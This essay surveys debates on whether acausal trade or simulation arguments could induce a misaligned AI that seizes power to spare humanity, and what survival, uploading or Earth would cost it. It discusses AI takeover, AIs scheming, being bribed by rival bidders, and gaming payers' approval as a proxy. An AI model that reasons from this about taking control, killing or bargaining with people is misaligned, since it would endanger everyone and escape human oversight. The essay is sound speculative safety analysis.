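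Suppose the AI will hand its universe to whoever is most likely to be simulating it. If humans are the only simulators, they can get a universe with a few computers. But a staple maximizer elsewhere could run twice as many simulations and ask for the universe to be turned into staples. Humans could then run twice as many as the staple maximizer. The staple maximizer would still profit from winning as long as it spent less than a universe, weighted by measure, so the bidding could continue until the winner had spent almost as much as it gained. Greenblatt expects such competition to push up the price of the AI's resources until nobody can get them cheaply.

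Humans would then have to offer the winner something worth having, so the AI's weakness would have gained them nothing.

A similar weakness could matter before any takeover. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that pursue goals such as high reward or continued deployment. Because these AIs often take few resources to satisfy, bidders in the same branch, such as other misaligned AIs or people who want power, could easily win them over. The AIs might even respond to incentives from someone who had never broken into the project that built them.

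A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that an AI open to his argument would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first. Someone else replied that the deal doesn't exploit the AI, since the AI ends up with more resources on average. This is a good reply for an AI that gives up one planet to receive ten, but it doesn't help with Matolcsi's more ambitious request, under which the AI would give up a universe for something any number of bidders could provide.

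Another objection was that the simulators know whether the AI's world is real, while the AI doesn't. A commenter compared them to someone who tosses a coin, looks at it, and then invites you to bet on heads at odds of 99 to 1. You would be wise to refuse, because the coin tosser profits from knowing the result. Matolcsi's simulators, however, lose ten planets whenever a simulated AI accepts, and the AI should worry more about whether they will hand over the planets.

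Humans might have a head start with an AI that considers only the effects of its actions. A distant updateless AI gains nothing by bribing such an AI unless the recipient can work out that it is being bribed, and the recipient has no reason to look for bribes. But human writers have described their offer in text that the recipient may read. If it thought of human simulators first and bound itself to leave people alone, other bidders would be too late to change its decision.

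The AI might also think of so many possible simulators that it had no idea what they wanted. It might then ignore them all or obey whichever seemed most likely. Matolcsi lists this as a way his plan could fail, but he doubts that many simulators would seem as likely as a successful humanity. Greenblatt thinks the number of possible simulators is irrelevant to an AI that compares total payments.

### Sale to nearby aliens

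Soares thinks the most likely buyers are aliens in the AI's branch. The AI would store scans of people's brains during its takeover, then sell the scans to other civilizations it met as it spread through space. He expects these sales to contribute much more to what people should anticipate after a takeover than any insurance pool. Some buyers might want to give people good lives, and others might have purposes of their own.

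He came to think that Matolcsi's simulations did the same thing with unnecessary steps. Suppose a civilization hides from a local AI and rewards the AI with two stars if it gives its makers one. The civilization could instead show itself, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give them a second star to live around. Everyone ends up with the same number of stars either way. For the direct purchase to work, the AI only has to expect such buyers early enough to save the scans of its makers.

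A nearby buyer can inspect the scans and hand over the payment directly, so it and the AI don't have to predict each other's behavior, as they would if the buyer were in another branch. The measure ratio also doesn't reduce the payment, because both are in the same branch. Nearby aliens could be rich even if humans almost never win, which would leave distant human payers poor.

But a buyer would probably have to pay much more than one star. At Ord's rate, one star makes up for less than a five-thousandth of a second of delay. If scanning everyone takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, the AI gives up at least a billion stars, so a buyer would have to pay about a fiftieth of a galaxy. If the AI thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of meeting a buyer, it would need to expect a payment of a fifth of a galaxy from any buyer it does meet. A civilization with billions of galaxies could afford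 that. One star would be enough only if the AI was going to scan people anyway, perhaps to study them, and only had to keep the data.

The AI might have to wait a long time to be paid, because it couldn't meet the nearest expanding aliens for at least 50 million years under Matolcsi's assumption about them. If there are no aliens within reach, nobody will ever buy the scans. Selling copies to several civilizations would bring in more, but the first buyer could also make copies and sell them for less.

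These sales would compete with the original deal only in some cases. An AI that expects to sell scans doesn't need to keep the people alive, but it can do both if distant payers pay for the extra delay. Soares's buyers are therefore a substitute when nobody else can pay enough to keep people alive. They would outbid the human payers only if they insisted on sole ownership, or if keeping people alive made the scans less valuable to them.

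### Which deals come first

In one proposal, an AI would trade first with the winners of the AI race, human or not, in branches that separated from its own after a recognizable date, such as the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date defines a starting group that all the parties can identify without communicating, and they can predict each other because they share most of their history. Once they have made their deals, they would trade as a coalition with branches that split off earlier, and later with other species. Universes with different physical laws would come last, because their inhabitants' wishes are hardest to guess.

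This order favors humans over crocodiles, since any surviving branches of humanity would be part of the negotiations from the start. But if Soares is right that humans almost never succeed in branches that separated so recently, nearly all the members of the first group would be misaligned AIs. They would settle how to use one another's resources before the more successful human branches, which separated in earlier centuries, could join the negotiations.

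The commenter who raised the case of the reptiles expected the opposite order. Before thinking about who might be simulating it, an AI that realized some coalition had far more measure than humanity would commit to finding out what that coalition wanted. It would then deal with humans only if the coalition cared about them or left it free to do so. This order makes sense if the strongest partners can offer more, but the AI would have to predict minds it knows very little about.

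Another proposal is to work out which norms most civilizations would accept, instead of making deals with individual partners. An AI that followed such norms could earn favorable treatment from many civilizations without having to predict each one. For example, a norm against entering another civilization's home without its consent would protect humans even if nobody made an offer for them. But an AI might not find these norms compelling enough to follow.

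An AI can make many deals in any order. Faville expects it to use the profits from one trade in the next, unless each trade means later partners have to offer it more. A deal to spare humans is different because the AI has to decide how to treat people during the takeover, when, as Greenblatt noted, it may still be poor at predicting distant civilizations. If it spares them, it can still sell scans of them later or renegotiate with a coalition. If it kills them after scanning them, it can sell only the scans, and if it kills them without scanning them, it has nothing to offer anyone who wanted those particular people.

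## What the payment buys: survival, freedom, Earth or growth

An AI could spare humanity by leaving everyone free on Earth, or by scanning everyone's brain and storing the files. It could also give the survivors a star, a galaxy or a share of the whole universe. These outcomes are very different for the people involved, but most of the AI's loss comes from having to work around people at all, and some of the larger gifts add very little to it.

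The table lists outcomes from least to most generous. It assumes a patient AI that is secure in its power, a month's delay to build shelters, and a year's delay to keep Earth livable. A "further" amount is added to what the AI has already given up to store people's minds or keep them alive.

| Outcome | What the AI gives up | Who would pay | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored minds | About 1 in 1 trillion | Collectors, and anyone who might revive people later | Scans of a few thousand people |
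| A simulated population | Less than a further 1 in 10²⁵ | Payers who regard a copy as a survivor | The same people simulated at home |
| A small living population | At most 1 in 60 billion | Payers who want the species to continue | A human colony at home |
| Everyone free on Earth | About 1 in 5 billion | Payers who don't want living people to die | None that keeps the same people alive |
| The solar system | At most a further 1 in 10²¹ | The same payers | A well-kept Earth |
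| A galaxy | A further 1 in 20 billion | Payers who want the survivors to have room to grow | A few thousand stars |
| 1% of the universe | 1 in 100 | Very few | The same growth at home |

### Matolcsi's price list

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi says what he would pay for several of these outcomes:

- Ten planets if the AI leaves people alone on Earth, where they can raise children and carry on with their own projects. He would reduce this in proportion to the number of people the AI kills.
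- Two planets if at least some people stay alive and free permanently.
- Two planets if the AI kills everyone physically but runs their uploads in a virtual world. His superintelligent advisers would first have to assure him that the copies have experiences like those of physical people.
- Ten more planets for improvements to Earth that he approves of and its inhabitants don't really object to. His examples are ending animal suffering without bothering people, and a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who agree to it.

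With eight billion people alive, the AI loses one planet of the basic payment for every 800 million people it kills. Once it has killed 80% of them, the payment has fallen to two planets, the minimum it receives for leaving any free population, so it loses nothing by killing another billion. Payers could fix this by giving two planets for any free survivors, plus up to eight more in proportion to the share of people who live.

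Offering to pay for uploads raises the payment needed to keep people alive. Matolcsi would pay more to an AI that cared about delay, so the proportions matter more than the number of planets. Suppose the paying and lost worlds have equal measure, and the AI loses three galaxies by leaving people alive but only a fiftieth of a galaxy by scanning them and letting them die. If payers offered nothing for uploads, the AI would leave people alive for any payment above three galaxies. If they offered a fifth of the full payment for uploads, the full payment would have to exceed about 3.7 galaxies. At 3.5, the AI would gain half a galaxy by leaving people alive and 0.68 by scanning them.

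But if the payers have only two galaxies to offer, only the offer for uploads saves anyone. When payers don't know how much the AI will lose, offering something for uploads makes it less likely that everyone dies but more likely that people lose their bodies.

### Scans and simulated people

Stored scans would probably appeal to the most buyers. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader argued that a young AI doesn't yet know who will pay, and that storing scans preserves nearly all its options. The AI can use them to rebuild the solar system later, so it loses only the buyers who insist that the original continue uninterrupted. Some buyers might prefer people in storage to a population that has spent millions of years developing in poor conditions.

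Many of these buyers would accept less than the whole population. A buyer who is only curious about humans could learn most of what there is to know from a few thousand scans. Another reader thought that even a wish for living humans might be satisfied by a substitute that takes few resources, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

An AI that has the scans can run them using very little of its resources. Payers who believe that a person survives as a running copy might pay for this, but they could also run copies at home. A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that the payers need only persuade the AI to kill everyone instantly and painlessly, since they can then simulate the same people themselves. The commenter wondered what sort of view would lead someone to accept Matolcsi's deal but reject this one.

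Believing that a copy is a different person would be enough reason to pay the AI. So would wanting to revive the people who actually died, since the AI has their scans and payers in another branch don't.

Some people would consider uploading a form of death. Redwood Research doesn't count it as death if people consent, or if they would be fine with it on reflection. One commenter asked about an AI that leaves people to choose between dying, living in a basic shelter and having a simulated life a thousand times richer. Most people might choose the simulation, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". A second commenter thought many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

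Greenblatt replied that it seems natural not to upload people who regard uploading as death if there is any better option, especially since keeping them physically alive takes few extra resources. This is persuasive if the payers want to give people what they themselves want. But an alien that thinks it knows better might pay for uploads, believing that the objection is mistaken and that people would drop it within a month.

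### A remnant or the whole population

A payer who wants the human species to continue may be satisfied with a few thousand survivors. But human payers live in branches where the species has already survived, so only those who care about each separate Earth have a reason to pay to save a few thousand people in another branch.

Without payment, such remnants may be rare. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back instead of waiting for industry to kill them. If he is right, a small population would survive mainly if an AI deliberately kept one. Paying for remnants could then lead an AI to spare a few people instead of none, but it could also encourage the AI to keep only a few.

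The AI may not have to preserve Earth to save everyone. A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal suggested moving people to a space station of about a trillion tonnes, which is 125 tonnes per person and less than a billionth of Earth's mass. The AI could then take Earth apart for its factories and turn another planet into a new Earth a few thousand years later. It would offer people happiness and immortality as compensation.

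If moving everyone to the station takes a month and keeping Earth livable takes a year, payers who accept the station pay one twelfth as much. Matolcsi's basic payment is for people to live freely on Earth, so he would presumably pay less for the station. Someone who also cares about the forests and animals would have another reason to refuse the station.

Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would give AIs reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. In the same comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the reader who expected AIs to prefer stored scans thought there was less than a 10% chance that trade would let people "straightforwardly" survive.

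A ten-billionth of the AI's resources would make up for about half a year of delay. By Greenblatt's estimates, that is plenty for shelters but might not be enough to preserve Earth. So even if he is right about the 75%, people could survive but lose Earth.

The number of AIs and payers could also matter. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers several AIs that all care about humans to some degree. When one AI gives people resources, all the AIs benefit, so each would prefer that another did it. Distant payers could have the same problem if each cared about our survival but hoped that someone else would pay for it. An insurance pool is one solution, because its members know that if they hold back, others who reason like them will too.

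### From Earth to a galaxy

By Ord's figures, an AI that delays its expansion by a month to keep people alive loses at least 17 billion stars. Leaving the survivors the Sun as well would increase that loss by at most one part in 17 billion. Greenblatt therefore thinks a trade in which humans eventually control the solar system is "pretty doable". He thinks most of the payment would go toward preventing earlier violence that would have helped the AI take over or saved it time.

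Payers would do much better to let the AI use the solar system first and return it after a few decades, when it has plenty of other stars. Early on, the AI may need the Sun's energy and the material of the other planets. If it had to leave the entire solar system alone from the first day, it would have to build its industry around another star. The nearest is more than four light years away, and the journey alone would lose it about a dozen galaxies.

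Giving the survivors a whole galaxy would lose the AI about as much as a four-month delay. That would increase its total loss by a third if it had already spent a year keeping Earth livable, but make the loss five times as large if it had spent only a month building shelters.

Restraint during the takeover could lose the AI far more than a galaxy. Even an extra one-in-a-million risk of defeat would lose it 20,000 galaxies on average, and payers who could make up for that would hardly notice giving up one more. Greenblatt thinks payers could pay the AI to avoid almost any harm on a human scale, except harm it needs to do to take and secure power.

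Owning a galaxy might make the survivors more dangerous to the AI, because they would have the material and time to build a powerful AI of their own. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes agreed that leaving people one star isn't a big deal, provided they can't interfere with the rest of the AI's plans. If owning a galaxy gave the survivors even a one-in-20-billion chance of defeating the AI, that risk would double the AI's expected loss. The AI could protect itself by forbidding them advanced technology, but then they couldn't build starships and would have little use for a galaxy.

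A few people could make this payment. If the paying worlds have a tenth of the measure of the lost ones, each paying civilization has to give slightly more than ten galaxies. Under Matolcsi's equal division of the universe among eight billion people, four people together would own that much.

It is less clear why they would want to. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars contains about twelve stars for every person now alive. A payer who wants these people to live well could stop at a small fraction of that. The rest would be for descendants who don't exist yet, and a payer who wants more people to exist can settle them in its own territory.

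### Why a large share is out of reach

Letting the survivors keep a fixed fraction of their universes requires a much larger payment. If the paying worlds again have a tenth of the measure, each civilization must give more than a tenth of everything it owns for the survivors to keep 1%, and more than everything it owns for them to keep 10%.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post proposed that the AI leave people one millionth of all resources, or 20,000 galaxies, which for them would be like living in a less dense universe. Each paying civilization would have to give one part in 100,000 of its resources, equal to the holdings of 80,000 people. That is still conceivable, but a thousand times as many people as Matolcsi needed in his example.

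Payers with linear values have no reason to pay for humanity's growth into other galaxies, because they would have to give up galaxies that they could fill with people themselves. Other payers would pay for Earth because they care about the people on it, but they don't care in the same way about billions of empty galaxies.

Habryka similarly argues that trade in general may let humans choose which branches they hold their resources in, probably after AIs have taken a cut, but can't increase the total. Greenblatt agreed that Soares had argued well against the idea that AIs would give people a large fraction of resources, and disputed only Soares's claims about tiny fractions.

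Payers with sharply diminishing returns could be an exception. Suppose humans win in half of all branches, and someone values each branch by the logarithm of what humans own there. If the winners keep everything and humans in the losing branches get one star each, the losers own at least 21 powers of ten less than the winners. If the winners give away half, humans in every branch own nearly half a universe, and the winners have lost only a factor of two. This person would happily pay for a large share.

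But people can give only what they own. If one owner in a hundred held such values and gave up half of what they owned, the survivors would keep at most half a percent of each lost universe. Others with diminishing returns, such as Kosoy, would want to buy much less. So a small minority can pay for Earth, but most owners would have to agree before the survivors could get close to half a universe.

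People with linear values may still want to change what happens in the rest of the AI's universe. If an AI wanted to fill that universe with something horrifying, Matolcsi would consider "a bigger deal" than one for Earth. The AI would commit to not doing the most objectionable things in exchange for a large payment outside the simulation. If it could leave out the suffering and still achieve 99% of what it wanted, payers with equal measure would have to give slightly more than 1% of their resources. A total utilitarian who would refuse to give ten planets for Earth might agree to this, because it would prevent suffering across an entire universe.

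### Whether anyone can specify freedom

Soares raised a more basic difficulty in his 2022 essay: people can't trade for something unless they can say what it is. For simplicity, he imagined people who only want diamonds and tell the AI that a diamond is made of carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI replies that this leaves so much open that its best guess may be almost worthless to them. A good future is much harder to define than a diamond, and defining it is an unsolved part of the alignment problem.

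Matolcsi answers that the AI doesn't need a definition. In training, it learned to predict which actions people would rate highly. If it thinks it may be in a simulation, it has to predict which actions the simulators will reward. This is harder because it has never dealt with them, but he considers it a normal prediction problem and "not even super hard". He also wants the AI only to leave people alone, not to bring about the best possible future, and he thinks it can work out roughly what leaving them alone means.

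His answer is convincing for the main cases. Any AI clever enough to take over the world can predict that human payers will disapprove if it kills everyone. But the AI gains by doing the least it can get away with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* mentions reward hacking, in which a trained system pursues a measured proxy instead of what its designers wanted. The payers' approval could be such a proxy. Simulators with superintelligent advisers would be much harder to fool than human raters, but they would still judge by their own standards.

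Even Matolcsi's modest request leaves a lot to judgment. The AI has to stop people from building a dangerous rival or wiping themselves out, and he wants it to intervene as little as possible. But to be sure of catching every attempt, it might have to read everyone's messages. It might also have to forbid research that people would need to cure diseases or travel to other stars. People could disagree about whether a population under these restrictions was free, and the AI would have a reason to interpret "free" in whatever way made it safest.

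The AI might also change what people want. Redwood Research counts it as a death if an AI "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it". Matolcsi's rule for improvements offers some protection, because he would largely defer to what people in 2024 would have approved of. An AI therefore couldn't satisfy him just by persuading the inhabitants to accept something awful.

Resources don't necessarily bring control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, as something people may value in addition to what they consume. People could own the whole solar system and be safe for a billion years without being able to change any rule the AI had made for them.

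Soares thought alien payers would be especially likely to buy something humanity wouldn't want on reflection. In 2024, he worried that they might buy each person freedom and a "wish-budget", which many people wouldn't survive. His earlier essay described a similar outcome, in which people live in a simulated world that immediately gives them exactly what they wish for, and most soon go mad. Human payers would be less likely to make this mistake, because they know how often people regret getting what they wanted.

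Aliens might also not want people to be free. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expected many aliens to pay for "a pretty nice zoo" designed partly for their own purposes, and thought they might respect our choices about as much as we respect those of trees.

Greenblatt asked what humans would do in the aliens' place if they kept control of their future and met a species that wanted to go on living on its planet instead of becoming material for computers. He doubted that humans would do anything to it as bad as killing it. A reader replied that humans would probably refuse to let the species have a superintelligence, and might upload its members against their wishes because the benefits were so large.

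Another reader imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to build a paperclip maximizer and let it turn them and their children into paperclips. The reader predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand intervention by force. So even kind payers may want a species to survive without wanting it to do whatever it likes.

### Asking for the world back

Matolcsi initially hoped to get much more from an AI with limited goals. Such an AI might care only about surviving, protecting its reward signal or completing a difficult but bounded task. It gains very little from its last billion galaxies, so it might be willing to return nearly everything.

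*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes asking a misaligned AI to build a successor that is aligned with humanity and give it power. The successor could have a built-in rule to protect the old AI and leave it enough room for its task. If a simulated AI did this, the simulators would guarantee its survival or success. If it only spared the humans, they would give it a 50% chance of being shut off. If it harmed people unnecessarily, they would give it at most a 25% chance of survival.

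Suppose the AI is certain to survive if its world is real and it keeps power, but there is a 1% chance that the successor would fail to protect it. Handing over power then gives the AI a better overall chance of survival than merely sparing people if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that humans are simulating it. If the successor would fail 10% of the time, that estimate has to be above one in six.

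Matolcsi recognized that the offer could reward AIs for taking over, so he added another rule. If an AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets people train its values away, the simulators save a copy from before the training. They later revive the copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and gave the world back.

After the discussion, he thought this plan was likely to fail because of competition from other simulators. He admitted that an AI would probably be unwise to give everything to humans in these circumstances. The plan also depends on the AI not being updateless. He still thought it was worth including, because he didn't find it extremely unlikely that it would work on the first AI to take over.

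The plan also reintroduces the problem of defining a good future. To build an aligned successor, an AI needs some idea of what people would ideally want, which it doesn't need if it only leaves them alone. Matolcsi has no clear definition of "human-aligned", but he expects that humanity's successful descendants will have one and that the AI will be able to predict it. A wrong prediction would be much more serious here than in the deal for Earth, since the successor would control the whole universe and people might be unable to correct it.

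### Survival as a catastrophe

If the AI won't return the world, people who keep the solar system have at most one of the 10²¹ stars they could have reached. Habryka therefore objected when Matolcsi and Greenblatt described an AI takeover as having a high chance of killing billions, calling this "completely the wrong magnitude". He argues that a few billion deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, while a takeover would destroy humanity's entire future. He believes most people would agree, and says he has never met anyone outside effective altruism who cares only about the welfare of people alive today.

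He also thinks it is misleading to say the AI would leave people alone, because it would take apart everything they know and remake it for its own purposes. If someone in another branch paid for their survival, the survivors would still be powerless, and the payers would have given up something just as valuable to save them.

Matolcsi agrees with part of this. He writes that if value increases in proportion to resources, keeping only Earth is still "a huge tragedy", and people should try to prevent a takeover in the ordinary way. But he doesn't accept that the survival of everyone now alive is a detail. He wants to save his friends and their children, and for that purpose a single planet is nearly as good as a galaxy.

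One commenter predicted that under the deal, humanity would be dead or worse in most branches. In some, it would live meagerly, confined to Earth, and in the rest it would look after solar systems full of AIs it owed payment. If successful civilizations can pay for every world lost to AI, as Matolcsi argues, more people would survive, but they would be confined to Earth.

Greenblatt shares Habryka's concern for the distant future and suggested a description that begins with humanity losing control of it. He was less sure that ordinary moral views depend so heavily on scale. He doubted that most people would consider it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in control of Earth and the solar system, though nobody in the discussion had asked people about this.

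People who agree on every figure for delay, measure and price can still disagree about how much the payment achieves. Someone with linear values would consider saving the solar system hardly better than extinction, because it is worth so little compared with the reachable universe. But someone who cares mainly about people now alive would think that saving it makes up for most of what a takeover would destroy.

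Greenblatt considers a misaligned takeover worse, by his own values, than human extinction from something like an engineered disease. After such a disease, primates or other close relatives would probably evolve into another intelligent civilization, and he would rather leave the universe to them than to the AIs. A payment that saves everyone on Earth would still leave the AI with the rest of the universe.
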